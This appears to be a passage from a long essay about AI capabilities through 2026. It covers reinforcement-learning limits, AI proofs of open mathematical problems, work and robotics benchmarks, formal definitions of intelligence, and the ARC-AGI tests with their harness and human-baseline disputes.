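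Other researchers thought the training had been too short. At NVIDIA, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. *ProRL* (2025) reports that it solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, but the earlier pattern remained on some mathematics tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's ability if problems come in a suitable order. Practice on easier problems can prepare a model to succeed occasionally on harder ones and so begin learning from them, which would address the method's main weakness.

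Reliability and ability are also less distinct than the dispute suggests. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If training makes each step 90 percent reliable, the model will succeed about one time in three, and it can then learn from proofs that use this one as a step. AlphaGo Zero progressed from random moves in much the same way. The 2025 study shows that a particular round of training may stop well short of this, but it does not show that all such training must.

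### Open problems solved in 2026

These studies used problems with known answers. An open problem is a stricter test of whether a machine can go beyond the human record, because the record doesn't contain the solution. Reinforcement learning probably helped models begin to solve such problems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI names reinforcement learning, along with pretraining and alignment, among the big bets behind that model. But nobody outside the companies can separate its contribution from those of larger models and more computation per problem.

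In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. The conjecture was that, for many points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than the number of points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model found the disproof while the company was evaluating it on open research problems. People had chosen the problem, and nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no person deserved credit for the solution. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later, human researchers adapted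 the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture.

On October 6, OpenAI released its model's results on 372 problems, chosen from about 4,000 it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 percent and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took about three hours of the computation available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, which they very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. Most results came from a single prompt, so people contributed little beyond the question and the existing literature.

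That literature mattered a great deal. The mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that his favorite trick, and two papers built on it, had turned up in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". The new part in this case was seeing where a known idea could be useful.

Later that month, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver marks each of *n* statements true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves at most three statements. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, even the best method needs time that grows like 2 raised to some fixed fraction of *n*. The new algorithms are faster than that for any fixed fraction, once *n* is large enough. OpenAI published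 its refutation on October 26 with a proof checked in Lean and no human authors. Anthropic published another, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Researchers posted simpler versions within days.

Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis took much more human help. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would mean that prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. In August 2026, someone at Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed to solve it, but raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

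Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 after working with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he writes that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right version of that combination for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts with one of OpenAI's October 6 results, so by then the record that a machine could build on included other machines' work.

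The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the logic. Mathematicians therefore know the proof is correct, but it will take them much longer to understand it.

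### What the proofs count for

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, which reduces the risk that famous successes mislead readers about what is easy for AI. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. The count includes solutions by people with heavy AI assistance as well as by AI alone, so it doesn't measure what AI can do unaided. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the results don't suggest that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

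The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measures unaided work more directly. It gives each AI system $300 per problem to work alone on 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent. By comparison, OpenAI's model produced publishable results on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems it received in October.

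Another reservation is that AI proofs may not be very original. Scientific American wrote that an AI proof about covering networks with loops combined methods people had already tried and got slightly more out of them. The magazine suggested that companies were finding problems that looked hard but were easy. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, considered that suspicion reasonable until November. But people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody could say afterward that it had been chosen because it suited machines.

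Even if every proof only recombined known ideas, the results would count against the experience argument. Human mathematicians collectively had nearly the same literature and had worked on some of these problems for generations, yet the machines got more out of it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a model was trained on more mathematics than any individual has read and also practiced on a huge number of problems whose solutions were checked. But both advantages come from learning faster than a person can, and neither required new observations of the world.

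### Work that is harder to check

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively. Much paid work is hard to test. A program can check a proof in Lean, but a client has to judge whether an architect's drawings are good, and two clients may disagree.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures this kind of work using real freelance projects such as architectural designs and animations. A project counts as a success if judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, so unclear feedback has evidently not stopped progress.

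GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers, but only about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects. The two scores are on different scales, and some of the freelance projects require skills, such as video editing, that have little to do with reasoning. Still, few people who could solve the mathematics problems would have expected a machine to have more trouble with the freelance work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

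The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Those tasks are largely in software and have checkable answers, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do half of all jobs that take a person three or four days. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it can't measure that progress as precisely.

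### Whether experiments still set the pace

In physical work the feedback can be clear but slow. Suppose a robot arm takes ten seconds for each attempt to pick up an object. Working day and night, it would need about a year and a half to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A hundred arms could do it in less than a week, but someone would have to buy and repair them.

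Simulation avoids much of that expense. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Real robots have also improved. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. That is impressive for one repeated job, but it would mean about 40 mistakes a day on a line that handles 1,000 parts.

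More machines can't speed up some experiments, such as long drug trials, and Silver and Sutton accept that the waiting could slow AI's progress. Waiting had almost no effect on mathematics in 2026, where checking a result took hours or days. Research on AI itself falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but large ones need a lot of expensive hardware. Real-world experiments therefore still limit how fast medicine and much of engineering advance, but machines could learn more than people from the same experiments.

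### What one copy learns, every copy can know

Machines have another advantage when experience is slow to collect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in 2023 that copies of a model can each learn something different and share it instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned.

Copies of a model can share what they learn because they have identical parameters. Suppose a thousand copies each work on a different problem. Each uses its own results to calculate how every parameter should change. A program averages these changes and applies the same update to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each has learned from all thousand problems. Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike, so the strength of a connection in one person's brain would be useless in another's.

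People have to put what they know into words instead, and speech carries only about 39 bits per second. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to about 1.1 trillion bits, which would take about 900 years to convey in speech. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because an update to every parameter contains much less useful information than its size suggests. But apprentices spend years learning skills that a master can't fully explain, while a copied network has such skills immediately.

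Pooling experience has limits too. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2018 that adding more examples to each update speeds up training only to a point, after which extra examples mostly repeat the same correction. Identical copies also have the same weaknesses, so a thousand copies of KataGo would all have lost to the same ring of stones. Pooling experience helps most when the copies meet different situations, as robots in different factories would.

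### Learning after training

Most language models still learn much less continuously than Silver and Sutton describe. Developers train a model, release it and then don't change its parameters until the next version. During a task, the model can learn from the information in its context and write notes for later. Claude Opus 5.5 learned the text games in Learn2Play Bench this way, but a model loses such skills if its notes are lost.

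Notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. A new employee can write down where the company keeps its contracts, but not how to tell from a client's tone that a deal is about to fail. People learn the second kind through experience that makes lasting changes in the brain, whereas a model with fixed parameters has to work it out again from its notes every time.

Some products come closer to continuous learning. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor said that several times a day it updated the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accepted. One resulting version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28 percent more often. Thousands of users' reactions served as the reward, and every user got the improved model. But the feedback was unusually quick and simple, because a programmer accepts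 or ignores a suggestion within seconds.

Updating a model separately for each user or company is harder. Training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem researchers have known as catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. A developer that had tested one version for safety would also have to keep testing the copies as they changed. Copies that have learned different things for months are no longer identical, so combining what they know is much harder than averaging their updates. Engineers may find ways around this, but for now a machine can't easily have both the individual experience of a long career and the instant sharing that Hinton described.

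## What tests of general intelligence measure, 2007 to December 2026

A model that stops learning when its developer releases it can still score very well on a test of what it already knows. Whether that score shows intelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition in 2007. Chollet published another in 2019, along with a puzzle test called ARC. By November 2026 the best models scored above 95 percent on all three versions of ARC, and people disagreed about what those scores proved.

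### Every environment at once

Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and, as Chollet recounts, summed them up as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a whole economy. In each one, the agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect, scaled between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments count for more, as simpler explanations do in Solomonoff induction. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a K of 20 has a weight of about a millionth.

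These weights can produce odd rankings. Suppose there were only two environments, one of 5 bits and one of 10. Agent A gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the second, so it scores 1/32, or 0.0313. Agent B gets 90 percent of the reward in the first and all of it in the second, but scores only 0.9/32 + 1/1,024, or 0.0291, so it ranks below A even though A fails completely at the harder task. In the full sum, a subject that takes a long program to describe, such as organic chemistry, hardly affects the total.

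Nobody can calculate the full sum, partly because it covers infinitely many environments. The sum also requires finding the shortest program for each environment. To be sure that a 50-bit program is the shortest, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. The weights also depend on the programming language, because the same environment may need a longer program in one language than in another.

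Even so, the formula makes the idea of more-than-human intelligence precise. People have no special place on its scale. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because it relies on Solomonoff's method.

The formula favors fast learning, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is still working out what to do. But the formula doesn't penalize an agent for what it knew beforehand, so a big enough table of good moves would score well without learning anything.

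### Charging for priors and experience

Chollet's definition is meant to prevent this by dividing a learner's skill by its priors and experience. For a single course of training, it comes to:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Value is how much the person giving the test cares about the task. Difficulty is how much of the solution is missing from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. If the test only repeats those examples, the difficulty is zero and success adds nothing to the score. Priors are the part of the solution that the learner had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. If a learner has to see the same useful fact ten times before it remembers it, that fact counts ten times as experience. Chollet expresses difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of the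 length of the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose three programs learn to sort mail, and all reach 90 percent accuracy. The shortest program that reaches this accuracy is 1,000 bits long, the difficulty is 0.5, and the value is 1.

| Program | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 bits (0.2) | 600 bits (0.6) | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.56 |
| B | 200 bits (0.2) | 6,000 bits (6.0) | 0.9 × 0.5 / 6.2 = 0.07 |
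| C | 750 bits (0.75) | 50 bits (0.05) | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.56 |

An ordinary test would give A and B the same score. By Chollet's measure, A is almost eight times as intelligent as B, because it reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the experience. C needed a twelfth of A's experience, but the measure doesn't count this as intelligence, because C's designer had already supplied three quarters of the solution.

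Chollet's measure also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It leaves out computation, energy and time, which he treats as separate kinds of efficiency.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

ARC, now called ARC-AGI, is Chollet's practical substitute. It is meant to give every test-taker the same few examples and to require only knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and can collide. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, describes all three versions of the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

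In one public task from the first version, each example pairs a 3-by-3 grid that has some colored cells with a 9-by-9 grid. The larger grid contains a small copy of the whole pattern wherever the original had a colored cell, and is blank elsewhere. The solver must work out this rule from a few examples and draw the answer for a new grid. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

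Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the format and scoring, but its tasks combine more steps. In one public task, part of the grid is a key made of colored shapes with different numbers of holes. The solver has to color each of the other shapes to match the key shape with the same number of holes. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 task and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 task.

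Version 3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. In one game, ls20, the player steers a block through a maze and has to use certain tiles to change a symbol until it matches the one at the exit. The player has three lives and has to discover the rules and the goal by moving around.

To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", which would favor players from a particular culture.

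Version 3 compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. For each level:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the player took)²

Only actions count toward the score, so thinking does not lower it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a player that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25 percent of the credit. Beating the baseline can raise a level's score to at most 115 percent. Later levels count for more, and a level the player never completes scores zero.

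For example, suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A model finishes the first four in 10, 40, 30 and 80 actions and fails the last. Its level scores are 100, 25, 100, 25 and 0 percent. Weighted by level number, they average (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or 37 percent, although the model completed four of the five levels.

### From zero to a hundred percent

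Language models scored poorly on version 1 of ARC-AGI for years, even as they grew enormously. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

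Machine scores dropped again with ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that result for a version of o3 in April 2025. The average person scored 60 percent at the time. The next table tracks the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives only the highest score for each model family.

| Date in 2026 | Models | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
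|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

No leading model had scored above 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March, but the test remained hard for them for little more than five months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan moves.

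ARC Prize also holds an annual competition in which entries run on limited hardware without internet access. The 2025 winner scored 24 percent on version 2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent, the threshold for the Grand Prize, in the results announced on December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent. Tufa Labs won the version 3 competition with 72.56 percent.

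These entries show how far careful engineering can take a model that anyone can download. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. On ARC-AGI-3, it tries a few moves at a time and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files so it doesn't have to rediscover them. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card and scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. The model was not trained on the test games, but the entry's designer built it for this kind of test. ARC Prize wants its main leaderboard to show how well general-purpose models do without such preparation.

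### The same model, 37 points apart

The table above omits a dispute about the *harness*, the software around a model that determines what it sees, remembers and can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness suited to OpenAI's models and 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard one.

ARC Prize had at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores. It argued that a truly general intelligence would not need one, since people solve the games without any preparation. A harness can also contain its designers' strategies, in which case the score partly measures the designers' intelligence. The foundation had evidence of this from a harness that researchers built while looking at three of the games and then tried on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

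OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard harness handicapped its models. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 40 screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

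Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for the test and every customer could use them. He thought the comparison might be unequal because each company would use different settings, but found that acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

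| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly criticizes the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, because the two scores come from different harnesses. She notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning was set to "none". But the title overstates the harness's role. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, up from Sol's 7.8 two months earlier. With OpenAI's settings, Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier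 than the hidden ones on which Astra scored 99.9.

A more elaborate harness can raise an older model's score much more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan moves inside it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games without any change to its parameters. The team raised the score partly by rerunning games that had gone badly, using more reasoning, and keeping the better result. ARC Prize gives such scores little weight because designers can study the public games in advance. It has listed its own harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in, which scored 95.3 percent.

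People can help a model in two ways. They can tell it to write and test a theory of the game, which gives it a method that people devised. They can also let it keep its own reasoning from move to move, which gives it no information about the game that it hasn't already seen or worked out. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, but nobody would conclude that the person was unintelligent.

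This second kind of help also bears on the experience argument. Astra's score differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, even though its parameters and the games were the same. Its score depended heavily on what it could retain and reuse from its experience, as well as on how much experience was available.

### What the action count leaves out

Version 3's official score counts only what a player does from its first move onward. Under Chollet's definition, the knowledge and experience a player starts with would also count against it, but nobody knows how to calculate this for a language model trained on trillions of tokens. People also start with a lifetime of experience, as they did with the Atari games.

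Experience with the test itself is a particular problem. ARC Prize keeps its official puzzles secret, but a developer can have a model invent similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's color code, although the code was not in the instructions. The hidden games of version 3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

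The cost of running a model doesn't affect the score either, although ARC Prize reports it separately. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost about $0.00067, half a million times less. A more realistic comparison is the cost of paying a person, which was less than $20 per game. Participants received about $130 for a session of around nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

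Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum cut the cost of its run with the standard harness from $48,090 to $26,098, because better plans needed fewer moves and therefore fewer calls to the model. Its score also rose, from 38.6 to 62.7 percent.

### Small models with almost no experience

Some researchers remove the effect of earlier training by starting from random parameters and training their models only on the puzzles, with no English text.

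Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network learned from about a thousand puzzles, including the examples that accompany the test puzzles but not the test answers, and solved 44 percent of a public set from ARC-AGI-1. According to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a network called TRM, with only 7 million parameters, scored about 45 percent. CompressARC, which learns from one puzzle at a time by searching for a short description of its examples, solved 20 to 34 percent.

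GPT-4o had scored 5 percent on a different set of version 1 puzzles after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of years. The amount of experience therefore predicts scores poorly across very different kinds of learners, which counts against a simple form of the experience argument.

But these small models also benefit from their designers' knowledge. Vakde's network has a built-in representation of positions on a grid, and he points out that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network at all. It searches for short rules using handmade pattern detectors, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public version 2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. By Chollet's measure, such detectors are priors and should count against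 the program.

Small models also struggle with the harder puzzles. TRM scored about 8 percent on version 2 and Vakde's network 7 percent. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. Frieder's system, which started from a language model more than 2,000 times as large, scored 87.22 percent on the same leaderboard. Earlier training on text therefore seems to help even with puzzles that contain no words, although the much larger network and other design differences probably explain part of the gap.

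### Which people set the baseline

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans". According to its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. The study tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the others, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

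The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. Suppose ten people play a level, six give up, and the others finish in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. ARC Prize takes the third-best result of the four, so the baseline is 40. The six who gave up don't affect it. An earlier version of the scoring used the second-best result, which would have set the baseline at 30. ARC Prize changed this because one lucky early choice could make a level's baseline almost impossible to match.

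OpenAI estimates from the records of the public games that the average tester scored 48 percent. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 puts the average between 40 and 80 percent. He thinks the squared penalty and the choice of baseline exaggerated the gap between people and machines at launch, when ARC Prize reported 100 percent for humans and less than 1 percent for AI. That criticism is fair, though even the lowest estimate, 40 percent, is far above the models' scores at launch. These estimates also mean that a machine that scores 100 percent is well above the average person.

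The median participant is a weaker baseline than the best person. Participants saw each game once, and many had no special talent for puzzles. Winners of puzzle championships would set a stricter baseline, and Astra's result on 96 percent of levels doesn't show how it would compare with them.

The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 at around 50 percent, which GPT-5.2 narrowly passed with 52.9 percent. But on some puzzles, only two of nine people had found the intended solution. If a puzzle has more than one reasonable answer, a person may reason well and still fail it, and a machine may pass by learning which answers the designers tend to prefer.

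### A test modeled on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human ability tests.

The definition covers ten areas, each worth 10 points out of 100:

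- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- reasoning about new problems, and working memory
- storing new long-term memories, and retrieving knowledge accurately
- vision, hearing, and speed

By this standard, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because a model with fixed parameters keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't reveal that weakness, since each game takes place within a single session.

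The main advantage of this definition is its broad coverage. From Chollet's point of view, its main disadvantage is that most of the ten areas measure skill without accounting for how the learner acquired it. A model that memorized a library gets the same credit for general knowledge as one that learned from a few books. The equal weights are also chosen, not derived from evidence, and a total can hide a serious gap. A model with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90 percent but might be unable to do any job that requires remembering what happened last week.

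Other tests, such as the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizon, measure finished work rather than abilities. They are closer to what employers care about, but are even less useful for judging how efficiently a model learns.

### What a perfect score can settle

The brain already shows that general intelligence is possible, so none of these tests is needed to show it. A machine that learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do is a second existence proof, though of a narrower ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it didn't claim in September that Astra had reached AGI.

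The claim that human intelligence is the highest possible is harder to test with these tests. ARC Prize discards any game that fewer than two people can finish, so people can finish every game in the test. It also limits the reward for playing better than the baseline, so a machine slightly better than a good human player and one vastly better could both score 100 percent. Hendrycks' definition has the same ceiling, because full marks mean matching an educated adult. A test of superhuman ability would need problems that no person has solved, or a score without an upper limit, like a chess rating.

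ARC-AGI-3 gives different learners the same experience only from the first move of a game, so the score matters less to the argument about experience than the conditions behind it. In its April technical report, ARC Prize argued that AI reasoning was tied to the knowledge in a model's training, while human reasoning was not. If that were strictly true, Astra should have failed at games unlike anything in its training data. It didn't, so either the model can reason well beyond its experience or its training included something closer to these games than outsiders know. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how much game-like material Astra was trained on.

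### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its test in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap" by requiring new ideas rather than known ones. The foundation says it is also exploring how to test whether an AI can improve itself.

Invention will be difficult to score. In the first three versions, the designers know an answer or a winning position in advance, so a solver only has to find something that somebody has already thought of. If the designers don't know the answer, they need another way to recognize a good one. A computer can check a new proof or time a new algorithm, but it can't determine whether a new concept is worth having. The foundation will also need a human baseline, and a 90-minute session with members of the public would be a poor way to measure how often people have an original idea.

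## How much room there is above the human level, debated from 2016 to 2026

A test with a maximum score can't show how far a machine could surpass people. Finding that out requires separating the mistakes people make because their minds are limited from those any mind would make. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala tried to do this using studies of human experts.

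Sotala was partly answering Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher who thought that uncertainty limits intelligence. Errors in a prediction grow the further ahead it reaches, and removing them takes exponentially more computation, so beyond some horizon a brilliant mind could predict little better than an ordinary one. Sotala accepted that such horizons exist but saw no reason to think people had reached them.

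### Recognizing and simulating

Sotala divides expertise into two parts, pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter recognizes most fires as a familiar type and knows at once what to do, much as a chess master recognizes a group of pieces. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter has to imagine what would happen. Before a rescue, the firefighter might picture attaching a harness in different places and notice that one placement would put dangerous force on the person.

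The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations are small, usually involving about three causes and six steps. In one of his examples, a professor forecast Poland's move to a market economy using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. The forecast was fairly accurate, although unemployment rose more slowly than predicted, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. Less skilled experts considered two factors and mostly followed their political leanings.

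A machine could simulate thousands of factors and, after a mistake like this one, add the government's caution to the model. It could also investigate several questions at once and combine the results. Sotala warned that adding memory chips would not be enough to do this, because human working memory seems to depend partly on separating relevant from irrelevant information.

Machines were already good at the other part, pattern recognition. By 2015, a program could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. Sotala also expected machines to learn a lot without live interaction. Chess students improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then checking it, and a machine could do the same with recorded conversations. Language models later learned in a similar way.

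Sotala also looked for signs that extra intelligence stops helping near the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people for decades. Within the top 1 percent of ability, 20 percent of the lowest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 32 percent of the highest quarter. In the same two quarters, 3.8 and 7.5 percent earned patents, as did 19 percent of a group selected as the top one in 10,000. The benefits show no sign of leveling off, though differences in schooling and ambition may explain some of them.

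### What forecasters can and can't see

Experts improve only where they get clear feedback about something predictable. The psychologist James Shanteau found that weather forecasters, accountants and test pilots generally perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts do not. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a report was right.

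Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting found that experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded that predicting such events was impossible. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

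Shorter-term forecasts proved easier. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The project graded their forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so lower is better. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)², or 0.08. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.5.

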